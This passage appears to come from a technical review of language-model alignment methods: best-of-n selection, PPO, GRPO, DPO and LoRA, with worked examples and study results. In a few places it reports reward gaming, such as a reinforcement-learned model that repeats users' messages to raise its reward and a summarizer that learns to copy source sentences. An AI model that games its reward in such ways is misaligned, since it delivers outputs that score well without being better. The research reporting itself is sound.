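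The check on the reward network was even weaker, because the 90 validation pairs were also training examples. A network that had memorised them, or one that gave every answer a high score, would have passed. The experiment also did not separately test questions from outside the 90, or compare the chatbot with a program that looks up the most similar stored question and returns its answer. That comparison would be a natural one because the chatbot sometimes repeats stored answers exactly.

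The language model was also poor. Navarrete-Parra and colleagues blame the incoherent answers on the small dataset and the machine translation, and they expect that original Spanish text and a newer model would help. But some answers were gibberish even though each was supposed to be the best of ten, so either all ten candidates were bad or the reward network failed to recognise a good one. A person could have read all ten candidates for a sample of questions to find out which was the cause, and so whether to improve the language model or the reward.

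The study supports the narrow conclusion that a developer with a few hundred ratings and very modest hardware can build a reward that picks answers one reader prefers. It doesn't show that the reward made DialoGPT understand questions better, because the same model processed the questions with and without the reward. It provides no evidence about reinforcement learning, which it did not use.

### Why selection cannot supply a missing answer

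Best-of-n can return an answer only if the model writes it at least once in n attempts. Selection can therefore make an answer at most n times as likely as it is in a single attempt. With n = 10, a correct answer that the model gives once in a thousand attempts will reach the user at most 1% of the time, even with a perfect reward model. If a mid-sized model never learned a fact, choosing among its guesses will rarely produce it.

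A model's coverage is the probability that it gives to good answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that coverage and the reward model's error together limit every method that samples and scores answers, however much computation it uses. A larger n compensates for poor coverage, but it also makes the reward model more likely to choose an answer that it badly overrates. In the researchers' tests on grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy rose with n and then fell.

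*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) expresses this trade-off as a limit on how far best-of-n can fall short of a better policy in win rate. One part of the limit shrinks as n grows, because more samples are more likely to include the good answers. The other part grows roughly as n · ε · ln(1/ε), where ε is the share of ordinary answer pairs that the reward model puts in the wrong order. At ε = 0.25, this second part already exceeds 1 when n = 3, which makes the limit uninformative because a win rate can't fall short by more than 1. For reward models of ordinary accuracy, the result therefore explains why a best value of n exists but doesn't predict that value.

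The two papers disagree on whether best-of-n is the best way to use the samples. Huang and colleagues found that it can fall short of the optimum even with a well-chosen n, and they propose a more cautious method that discounts high scores on unlikely answers. Sriraman and Block found that no method of sampling and scoring does substantially better than best-of-n. They disagree because they use different measures. Huang and colleagues use the average true reward, which a few rare but extremely good answers can dominate. Sriraman and Block use the win rate, which such answers hardly affect because it counts a narrow win the same as a large one. The win rate seems the more natural measure for chat, where people supply comparisons and nobody observes a true reward. On problems with right and wrong answers, the two measures are equivalent, and both papers find a well-tuned best-of-n optimal.

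### Selection compared with training

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues tried the same reward for selecting replies and for reinforcement learning. They trained a second model to predict a user's message from the reply, and used the probability it gave the actual message as the reward. This penalises bland replies, which could answer many different messages. Picking the best of 16 replies worked as intended. With reinforcement learning, the reward rose steadily, but the model learned to repeat the user's message because that made the message easy to predict. Selection presumably avoided this problem because 16 ordinary samples seldom include an exact copy. Zhang and colleagues did not limit how far training could move the model, and left that to future work.

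A fairer comparison gives both methods the same KL divergence, because either can gain more reward by moving further from the original model. For the RLHF objective, which subtracts β times the KL divergence from the average reward, mathematics supplies the ideal policy:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

It multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the Mars example with β = 0.5, the correct answer's weight becomes 0.4 × e², or 2.96, and the wrong answer's is 0.6, so the correct answer's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.83. Best-of-n also reweights the original answers, but by a factor that depends on each answer's rank. Gui and colleagues calculated that best-of-n's win rate is always within one percentage point of the highest possible at the same KL divergence, and that the gap is largest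 at n = 2.

These calculations describe ideal policies, which actual training may not reach. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) estimates the highest average reward possible at each KL divergence, using only samples from the original model. It tests summarization with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and safe answers with the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr. Best-of-n stayed on or near the limit throughout. Three common training methods, PPO, GRPO and DPO, fell well below it at every KL divergence tested, even though the comparison used the best run from an extensive search over training settings. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that training may use too few samples per prompt, or that the reward's scale may be badly suited to it.

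The result is about how efficiently a method raises a reward model's score, and a higher score need not mean a better answer. KL divergence is also a poor guide to how much computation a method needs. For large n the formula is close to ln n − 1, so each additional nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples. A trained model needs one answer per question, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues needed almost 10,000 at the far end of their range, which they call impractical for deployment.

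Training can also improve answers more than selection realistically can. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train a model to write code that draws pictures. Within 1,000 training steps, the model improved so much that an early checkpoint would have needed between one million and 100 million samples per prompt to match it, a range extrapolated from fitted lines. For mathematics, the paper cites earlier work in which 100 to 1,000 samples were enough to match the trained model. The advantage of training over selection thus seems to depend heavily on how often the original model succeeds.

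In theory, whether supervised fine-tuning beats best-of-n also depends on the circumstances. In *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, Seamus, Raman and colleagues compared the two methods on the artificial task of generating strings of bits. Fine-tuning on good examples did better when the model could represent the target exactly, and its advantage grew with the length of the answer. When the model could not represent the target exactly, the better method depended on how the model fell short.

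A developer can also combine the two approaches by training a model to imitate its own selected answers, so that selection happens during a single training run instead of at every use. Gui and colleagues tested this on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, sampling eight answers to each prompt. Fine-tuning on the best of the eight improved the model only marginally. Their method, BoNBoN, also trains on the worst of the eight. It came close to the win rate of picking the best of eight answers at each use, and barely changed the length of the answers. DPO models with similar win rates wrote answers nearly twice as long as before training, but the estimated KL divergence hardly reflected this change. The same reward model chose the training answers and judged the results, so the experiment measures how well the model copied the selection, and people might have ranked the methods differently.

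## Training the model itself: PPO, GRPO and DPO

With best-of-n, the model has to generate n answers to every question for as long as the system runs. Developers can instead use the reward during training to change the model's parameters, so that a single answer is more likely to be good. They mostly use three methods for this. PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) are reinforcement learning algorithms, in which the model writes answers, each answer receives a reward, and each update makes the better answers more probable. DPO (direct preference optimization) learns from preference pairs and, in its basic form, needs no separate reward model. All three methods start from the same objective.

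### The shared objective

Training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

E is the average over prompts x from the training set and answers y generated by the current policy, so the answers change as the policy does. The score r(x, y) comes from a reward model or from a program that checks the answer. The reference π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally the SFT model, and β controls the strength of the penalty for moving away from π_ref.

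Software estimates the KL term by computing ln π(y|x) − ln π_ref(y|x) for each sampled answer. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the penalty is also a sum with one term per token. A sampled token adds to the penalty if it is more likely under the current model than under the SFT model, and reduces it if it is less likely.

Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) call this preference collapse in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. A request for a poem would always produce the same poem, and an answer that the reward model badly overrates could displace all the others.

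The formula for this objective's ideal policy cannot be applied directly to a language model, because its rescaling step requires a sum over every possible answer. PPO and GRPO therefore approach the ideal policy by trial and error, while DPO uses the formula to avoid that search.

### One PPO update

A PPO update has five steps:

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the software records the probability of every token.
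2. The reward model scores each finished answer. The score counts as a reward at the last token, and the KL penalty applies at every token.
3. A second trained network, the value model or critic, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. Comparing these predictions with the actual rewards gives each token an advantage, which is positive if things went better than predicted.
4. The software limits how much any token's probability can usefully change on this batch, which is called clipping.
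5. An optimizer adjusts the policy to make tokens with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. It also adjusts the value model to predict better.

The advantage matters because a raw score doesn't show whether an answer was good for its prompt. If every answer to an easy question scores between 5 and 6, training on the raw scores would push up the probability of each one, including the worst. In the Mars example, the SFT model scores 0.4 on average, so a well-fitted value model predicts 0.4 before the answer begins. Ignoring the KL penalty, the correct answer has an advantage of 0.6 and the wrong one −0.4.

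Within an answer, the usual calculation is

A_t = δ_t + λδ_(t+1) + λ²δ_(t+2) + …, with δ_t = r_t + V_(t+1) − V_t.

Here r_t is the reward at token t, V_t is the prediction just before that token, and λ is a number between 0 and 1, often 0.95. If the prediction falls from 0.4 to 0 when the word "three" appears in "Mars has three moons", that word gets an advantage of −0.4. The words after it get 0, and the words before it get part of the penalty, reduced by a factor of λ per token. With λ = 1, the formula gives the actual remaining reward minus the prediction. A smaller λ relies more on the value model, which makes the estimates less noisy but adds more of the value model's errors to them.

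For the clipping, let ρ be the token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by the probability recorded in step 1. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is commonly 0.2. If a token had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.12 brings no further gain. If its advantage was negative, the limit is 0.08. Taking the minimum preserves the correction when an update has gone the wrong way, so a good token that has dropped to 0.05 still gets a push upwards. Clipping restrains the change made with one batch of answers, and the KL penalty restrains the total distance from the SFT model.

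PPO needs four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic (*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, 2025). It trains the policy and the critic, and uses the other two only for inference. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports that this takes more than three times the memory of SFT. Hardware that can only just fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model therefore can't run ordinary PPO on that model.

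### GRPO and a group of four answers

GRPO removes the value model. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and their average reward takes the place of the prediction. The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose the model answers a question four times and a checker gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a wrong answer says Mars has three moons, training pushes down the harmless word "moons" as hard as "three". Over many groups these errors tend to cancel, because harmless words also appear in correct answers. The remaining steps resemble PPO's, with the same ratio and clipping.

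Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes more weight. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the single success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The division can also magnify noise from a reward model. Scores of 1.21, 1.20, 1.20 and 1.21 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1, although the answers may be equally good. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, so questions that are far too easy or far too hard waste computation.

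Implementations vary. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, subtract the average but don't divide by the standard deviation, so the first example would give +0.5 and −0.5. They also leave out the original method's division by answer length, which made their training less stable. They update the policy only once per batch of answers, while it is still the policy that wrote them, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect.

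When developers do reuse a batch, the fixed clipping range treats rare and common tokens unequally. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002, it has doubled and hits the limit, while a fall from 0.99 to 0.80 stays within it. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes DPPO, which limits updates by how much probability has moved instead of by the ratio of new to old probability. With an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, DPPO raised the reward faster than GRPO and ended higher, both on Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and on Qwen3 with 4 billion. The Qwen3 model reached a length-controlled win rate of about 81% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat quality.

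### Deriving DPO

DPO starts from the formula for the ideal policy,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x).

Every reward thus corresponds to an ideal policy, and one can read the reward off the policy, apart from the term with Z(x). The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both, so the term that nobody can compute cancels. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training in place of π*, gives the DPO loss:

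−ln σ( β ln[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β ln[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Here y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. Training looks much like SFT, with two answers per example and a frozen copy of the starting model for comparison. It involves no critic, separate reward model or sampling.

For the pair of answers about Mars, both ratios start at 1, so the difference is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. When the probability of the correct answer has risen from 0.4 to 0.8 and that of the wrong one has fallen from 0.6 to 0.2, the logarithms of the ratios are 0.69 and −1.10. With β = 0.5, the scaled difference is 0.90 and the loss drops to 0.34.

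The loss would keep falling if training continued, whatever the value of β, because it approaches zero as the wrong answer's probability does. So if the same answer always wins in a dataset, nothing in the data stops the policy from drifting. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO enforces the KL limit only at the optimum, not during training, so it overfits more easily than PPO. IPO, one of many variants, trains toward a fixed gap between the two answers instead of an ever larger one.

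DPO also has no direct control over answers outside the dataset. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an example with three possible answers. The starting model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third. The only preference pair favours the first answer over the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the second answer has probability 0, so a policy that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the unseen third answer 90% of the time has the same loss as one that always gives the first. PPO can't produce the 10/90 policy, because the KL penalty for an answer the starting model never gives is infinite. The example is extreme, since language models give almost no text a probability of exactly 0, but Xu and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem when they trained small networks on an artificial task,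 where DPO raised the probability of one unseen answer from 0.11 to 0.23.

Basic DPO is offline, meaning the answer pairs exist before training starts, and other models often wrote them. In online DPO, the current policy writes new answers at every step, a reward model or checker ranks them, and the best and worst form the next pair. This brings back the sampling and the reward that DPO was designed to avoid, though it still needs no value model. Semi-online or iterative DPO is between the two, with the policy writing new answers periodically instead of at every step.

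Theory supports training on fresh answers from the model. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result by Song and colleagues that offline methods are guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the dataset covers the answers of every policy that training might produce. With online reinforcement learning, the dataset needs to cover only the best policy's answers, because the model's own mistakes can be tested during training.

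### The comparisons of 2024

Early comparisons of PPO and DPO on moderately sized models mostly favoured PPO. Ivison, Wang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model with both methods on each of five preference datasets (*Unpacking DPO and PPO*, 2024). PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across their tests. They also found that the quality of the preference data mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

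Xu and colleagues reported larger differences. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on about 170,000 comparisons of chat answers and used GPT-4 to judge the results. PPO's answer won in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, and the rest were ties. PPO's lead over iterative DPO was smaller, at 36% to 28%.

Their safety experiment shows how much offline DPO depends on its starting point. An SFT model trained on general instructions gave safe answers 42% of the time, as judged by a separate evaluation model. DPO raised this only to 55%, while PPO reached 99.5%. Fine-tuning on safe answers from the preference dataset before DPO raised the rate to 72%. Removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both unsafe brought it to 96%. Iterative DPO matched PPO's safety rate, but its answers scored much lower for helpfulness.

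The reward on programming problems came from a set of tests. The table shows the share of introductory problems that Code Llama solved within five attempts.

| Method | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 30.0% | 33.7% |
| Iterative DPO | 20.9% | 33.0% |
| PPO | 29.4% | 36.4% |

PPO beat iterative DPO at both model sizes, but at 7 billion parameters it did no better than SFT. The usual summary of this paper, that PPO wins everywhere, omits the comparison with SFT at 7 billion parameters.

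PPO's results also depended on careful tuning. On the same problems, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama, well above mid-sized, fell from 38.6% after SFT to 18.0% after PPO with a batch size of 64. It reached 44.4% when Xu and colleagues normalised the advantages, used a much larger batch and slowly updated the reference model towards the policy. The same changes made little difference to the 7-billion-parameter chat model. PPO may have been badly tuned in some of the earlier papers where DPO beat it.

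### What the comparisons of 2025 and 2026 add

The main 2024 comparisons of PPO and DPO varied both the algorithm and the data, because PPO trained on answers generated during training and ordinary DPO on answers collected beforehand. Lanchantin and colleagues separated the two effects. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they trained separate models for mathematics and chat. A program checked the mathematics answers, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the chat answers. The first column of the table gives the mathematics models' accuracy, and the other two give chat results in percent, as judged by GPT-4.

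| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

Offline DPO scores lowest, and the other methods are close together. Online DPO slightly leads GRPO with this judge, but with GPT-4o as the judge GRPO comes first on Arena-Hard, 54.3 to 50.4. Most of reinforcement learning's apparent advantage over DPO thus seems to come from training on the model's own recent answers. In the mathematics runs, generating new answers only every 100 steps worked as well as doing so at every step. This is convenient for a small team, which can then generate the answers in large parallel batches.

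The same experiments show why a method should be judged on more than one kind of test. Online DPO on chat prompts alone cut accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and mathematics prompts together gave 57.3%, close to the result of training on mathematics alone, and the chat scores remained high.

The starting point still matters in newer models. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compares DPO models from the Qwen and Gemma families with the original chat models, leaving out ties. When DPO started directly from the chat model, it won 47% of comparisons in both families. After an SFT stage, it won 82% for Qwen and 54% for Gemma, but SFT alone already won 79% and 50%.

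Researchers have also proposed dozens of changes to the DPO loss. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with 20 variants, five times each, using the same data and code. None was significantly better than the original after correction for the number of tests, and SimPO, which drops the reference model and divides each log-probability by the length of the answer, was much worse. Small differences are common in this literature. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proposes a variant that, when used to train Llama 3 8B Instruct, won 25.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 24.6% for DPO.

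Li also compared methods across model sizes. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) had tested 17 algorithms in about 3,500 runs, but Li notes that it used only one model size. The scores below are the share of grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) that the Qwen2.5 models answered correctly in the required format.

| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
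|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 85.8% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | not run |

Li concludes that the ranking reverses with size, since SimPO goes from last among these methods to first. Formatting explains much of this. With a more lenient method of extracting the final number from the answer, SFT at 7 billion parameters would score 3.9 points higher and SimPO 4.9 points lower, or roughly 80% and 81%. The extraction method matters even more for the 3-billion-parameter starting model, which scores 11% with the strict method and 63% with the lenient one. There is no GRPO result at 7 billion parameters, so the reversal concerns only methods that train on fixed data.

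A more robust result is that the choice of algorithm hardly mattered outside the training task. At 1.5 billion parameters, the methods differed by 19 points on GSM8K, but by only about half a point on harder mathematics and on three tests of general reasoning. On the general tests, no method changed the starting model's score by more than 0.3 points. In this experiment, training on one kind of problem taught the small model to answer that kind in the expected form.

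### What low-rank adapters save

Many people who train mid-sized models don't update all the parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the model and trains a small correction to its weight matrices. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) writes the correction to a matrix W of size d₁ × d₂ as

W′ = W + A₁A₂,

where A₁ has size d₁ × r and A₂ has size r × d₂. The number r is the rank, and it is much smaller than d₁ and d₂. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16 the two small matrices have 131,072 entries together, or 0.8% as many. After training, one can add the product to W once, so the finished model is no larger or slower than before.

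LoRA saves memory because common optimizers store several extra numbers for each parameter being trained. Cutting the trainable parameters to a fraction of a percent nearly eliminates that storage, though the frozen weights and the intermediate results of processing text still take up memory. In reinforcement learning, LoRA can also remove the need for a separate reference model, because the policy with its adapter switched off is the reference model. Santacroce and colleagues found that PPO with LoRA needed less memory than ordinary SFT. Their version, which also combines the SFT model and the reward model in one network, cut the time per sample by up to 65% compared with plain LoRA.

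At Google, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) measured smaller reductions in memory use in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. With LoRA, training a reward model used 43% to 74% of the peak memory of full training, while the reinforcement learning stage used 74% to 80% and ran up to 1.3 times as fast. They used a simpler algorithm than PPO, with a separate anchor model, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those of Santacroce and colleagues.

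Quality held up well with LoRA except in the smallest model. Sidahmed and colleagues trained three sizes of PaLM 2 to summarise Reddit posts and had a larger model compare the summaries with a fixed baseline. The largest won 87% of comparisons after full training and 86.5% with LoRA, and the middle one won 77.7% and 79.5%. The smallest won 48.4% after full training but only 31.7% with LoRA. The researchers describe LoRA's shortfall at this size as marginal, which is true of most of their tasks, but on this one it was 16.7 percentage points.

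Other evidence at 7 billion parameters is favourable. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) trained LLaMA 7B with PPO and LoRA and reached a win rate of 48%, against 47% for a published model with full PPO training and 37% for the SFT model. This worked without a KL penalty, presumably because such a small correction already limits how far the policy can move in such a short run. Leaving the adapter's scaling factor at its default lowered the win rate by about 6 points, more than half of the gain from PPO.

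*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, reports that in reinforcement learning LoRA performs about as well as full training, even at very low ranks. It cites the explanation that such updates need little capacity. A reward model supplies one number for a whole answer, whereas SFT supplies a target for every token, so there is far less information to store. *SRPO* (2026), which trains a model to learn from its own reflections on failed attempts, reports a newer result on reasoning that is consistent with this. Its rank-128 adapters reached 97.8% of full training's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, with about a third of the memory. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gap is about half a problem.

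### PPO below 500 million parameters

Most of these experiments used models of at least a billion parameters. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, investigated why PPO has a reputation for failing on much smaller ones. They trained five models, Pythia with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and SmolLM2 with 135 and 360 million, on simple children's stories from TinyStories, news articles from CNN/DailyMail and Wikipedia articles from Wikitext-103. Each of the fifteen combinations of model and dataset went through SFT on 10,000 examples, reward model training and 250 steps of PPO, all with LoRA. The whole project took about 16 hours of GPU time.

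Haque and colleagues made preference pairs without human judges. They used a real passage as the preferred text and a damaged version of it as the rejected one. They damaged the passage by cutting a sentence off halfway, shuffling the sentences, or substituting a continuation from a different example.

They identified three ways in which training failed:

- In some versions of the standard software, the LoRA adapter from SFT loads as frozen. The program writes answers, scores them and computes a loss, but the policy never changes. Haque and colleagues solved this by merging the adapter into the model's weights and attaching a new one. The merged model also serves as the reference.
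- In models under 200 million parameters, the probability ratio ρ could exceed one million within the first few steps. They attribute this to bfloat16, a compact number format with only two or three significant digits, in which the difference between two similar log-probabilities is mostly rounding error. Their remedy is to use the more precise float32 format for everything in the PPO stage.
- Extreme rewards could push the policy into incoherent text. As a safeguard, they rescale the rewards in each batch and cap them at three standard deviations, skip any small batch whose average ratio exceeds 5, and restore the last saved parameters if an update produces invalid numbers.

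The first failure is the most misleading because nothing crashes, and the developer may conclude that PPO doesn't help small models. The explanation of the second failure is probably incomplete. A ratio of one million means that two log-probabilities differ by almost 14. Rounding two ordinary values would produce a far smaller difference, so errors must also have built up elsewhere.

With all the repairs in place, every run finished, and perplexity stayed within 15% of its value after SFT. Haque and colleagues tested the repairs only on the 70-million-parameter Pythia with TinyStories. Without the repairs, the reward didn't change. When they unfroze the adapter by hand and used no reference model, training failed on the first small batch. The test shows that the repairs together keep training stable, but not how much each one contributes. It also doesn't show a benefit, since this model's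 reward fell slightly even with every repair.

The table gives the perplexity after SFT (lower is better), followed by the change in average reward from PPO.

| Model | TinyStories | CNN/DailyMail | Wikitext-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 51.4; −0.08 | 70.3; −0.19 | 115.1; −0.06 |
| Pythia 160M | 13.5; +0.24 | 29.4; −0.20 | 53.5; +0.04 |
| Pythia 410M | 6.5; +1.36 | 16.2; −0.26 | 25.4; −1.04 |
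| SmolLM2 135M | 7.0; +0.23 | 18.8; −0.19 | 24.4; +0.02 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 5.3; +0.72 | 12.7; 0.00 | 16.7; +0.27 |

The 410-million-parameter Pythia improved significantly on TinyStories, and the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 improved significantly on both TinyStories and Wikitext-103. The same Pythia became significantly worse on Wikitext-103, and the other eleven runs showed no clear change. SmolLM2's gain on Wikitext-103 is the weakest of the three, because its confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.50 and would include zero after a correction for fifteen tests. The intervals reflect only the variation between 200 prompts. Haque and colleagues trained each combination once, so another run might come out differently.

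Their capacity-headroom hypothesis is that PPO works at this scale if the SFT model is fluent, with a perplexity below about 20, and the reward model separates good text from bad. They argue that the number of parameters matters less. The mechanism is plausible. A model that mostly writes poor text gives PPO few good answers to reinforce, and its samples differ from the text the reward model was trained on.

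The fifteen runs support only part of the proposal. None of the seven runs above the perplexity threshold gained noticeably. Of the eight below it, five gained at least 0.2, and the three that gained nothing were all on CNN/DailyMail. In these data, low perplexity therefore looks necessary for a gain but not sufficient. Haque and colleagues can attribute the exceptions to an uninformative reward, but they give no threshold for when a reward is uninformative, so this explanation can be applied to any failure after the fact.

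Perplexity is also hard to separate from the other differences between runs. Four of the five gains were on TinyStories, the easiest text, and the largest gains were in the two largest models. Pythia and SmolLM2 divide text into tokens differently, so a perplexity of 20 doesn't mean the same thing for both. The results also don't worsen steadily as perplexity rises, although the paper suggests they do. The worst result is at a perplexity of 25.4, while the run at 115.1 hardly changed.

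The reported win rates, the best of which is 59.9%, don't provide independent evidence that PPO improved the model. Haque and colleagues calculated each rate from the means and spreads of the reward scores, assuming a normal distribution, rather than by comparing answers. The scores also came from the same reward model used in PPO training. Since that model learned to recognise cut-off, shuffled and mismatched text, a higher score means at most that the output looks less like damaged text. In the published example, a story about laundry stays on topic after PPO, while the SFT version repeats itself.

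Much of the advantage over existing chat models came from SFT. On TinyStories, the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 scored 1.69 after SFT and 2.41 after PPO, while the official instruction-tuned version scored 1.35. On CNN/DailyMail, the official version scored higher, 3.08 against 2.36. Haque and colleagues did not compare PPO with DPO, and they leave open whether the threshold applies to GRPO or to models with a billion parameters.

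## Do people prefer the answers after training?

Most comparisons of PPO, GRPO and DPO rely on a reward model or an automatic judge to decide which answer is better. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI ran three studies in which people read the answers and chose between them. The models in these studies are long out of date, but many later studies copied the design.

### Cheerful stories and copied sentences

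Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters on two kinds of task. One was to continue a passage from a book by about a sentence. Labelers saw four continuations and picked the most cheerful one or, for a separate model, the most vividly descriptive. After training on 5,000 such choices, the cheerful model beat the original in 88% of comparisons and the descriptive model in 86%. Using 20,000 choices brought no clear improvement.

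For the second task, summarization, labelers made up to 60,000 choices. The table shows how often they preferred summaries from a model trained with PPO but without SFT on example summaries.

| Compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96% | 91% |
| SFT model | 97% | 80% |
| SFT followed by PPO | 80% | 74% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

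The model's summaries lost only to the first three sentences of the source, and the model had itself learned to copy from the source. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Copying kept the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, and 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries contained only statements supported by the text, compared with 8 and 19 for the SFT model.

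The labelers did prefer summaries that copied, but Ziegler and colleagues had not meant to teach the model to copy. They had told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and they suspect that some labelers looked for copied text because this was a quick way to check a summary.

### Summaries after closer work with labelers

Several of the same researchers then changed how they collected the data. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often the labelers agreed with the researchers. They collected about 65,000 comparisons and trained models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT on summaries written by the posters and then with PPO.

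Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO model's summaries to those written by the original authors in 61% of comparisons, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times as large. The 6.7-billion-parameter PPO model did better still. 45% of its summaries received the top score of 7 for overall quality, compared with 20% for the SFT model of the same size and 23% for the original authors' summaries. The largest improvement was in coverage, or how much of the important information a summary included.

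The improvement carried over to news articles, which the models had not trained on. Labelers rated the larger PPO model's summaries 5.25 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.41 for its SFT counterpart. A model of the same size trained on news summaries scored 5.40, but its summaries were longer, averaging 300 characters to the PPO model's 175.

The comparison between PPO and SFT is not entirely fair, as Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge. Their labelers spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, but nobody spent the same time writing good summaries for the SFT model to imitate, so it learned from summaries Reddit users had posted. Some of PPO's advantage may therefore come from better data, and an SFT model trained on carefully written summaries might have closed part of the gap.

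### Why labelers chose the smaller InstructGPT

InstructGPT extended the method to the range of tasks that OpenAI's customers requested. Ouyang and colleagues trained versions with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and tested them on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. They compared each model's answers with those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model.

GPT-3's failure to follow instructions helps explain why people preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In one published example, a user asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories, while the InstructGPT model of the same size began a story about the frog. A larger model's extra knowledge doesn't help it win a comparison if it doesn't attempt the task. Labelers found that the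 InstructGPT models attempted the right task and kept to explicit limits, such as "two paragraphs or less", more often than GPT-3 did.

The choice of prompts probably helped the small model too. Customers mostly wanted open-ended writing, where a small model's gaps in knowledge are less obvious than in a quiz. Many prompts had also been written for earlier InstructGPT models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. But the results hardly changed on prompts customers had sent to GPT-3. The small model also stayed ahead when GPT-3 received a prefix with examples of how to follow instructions. Labelers who had supplied no training data ranked the models similarly.

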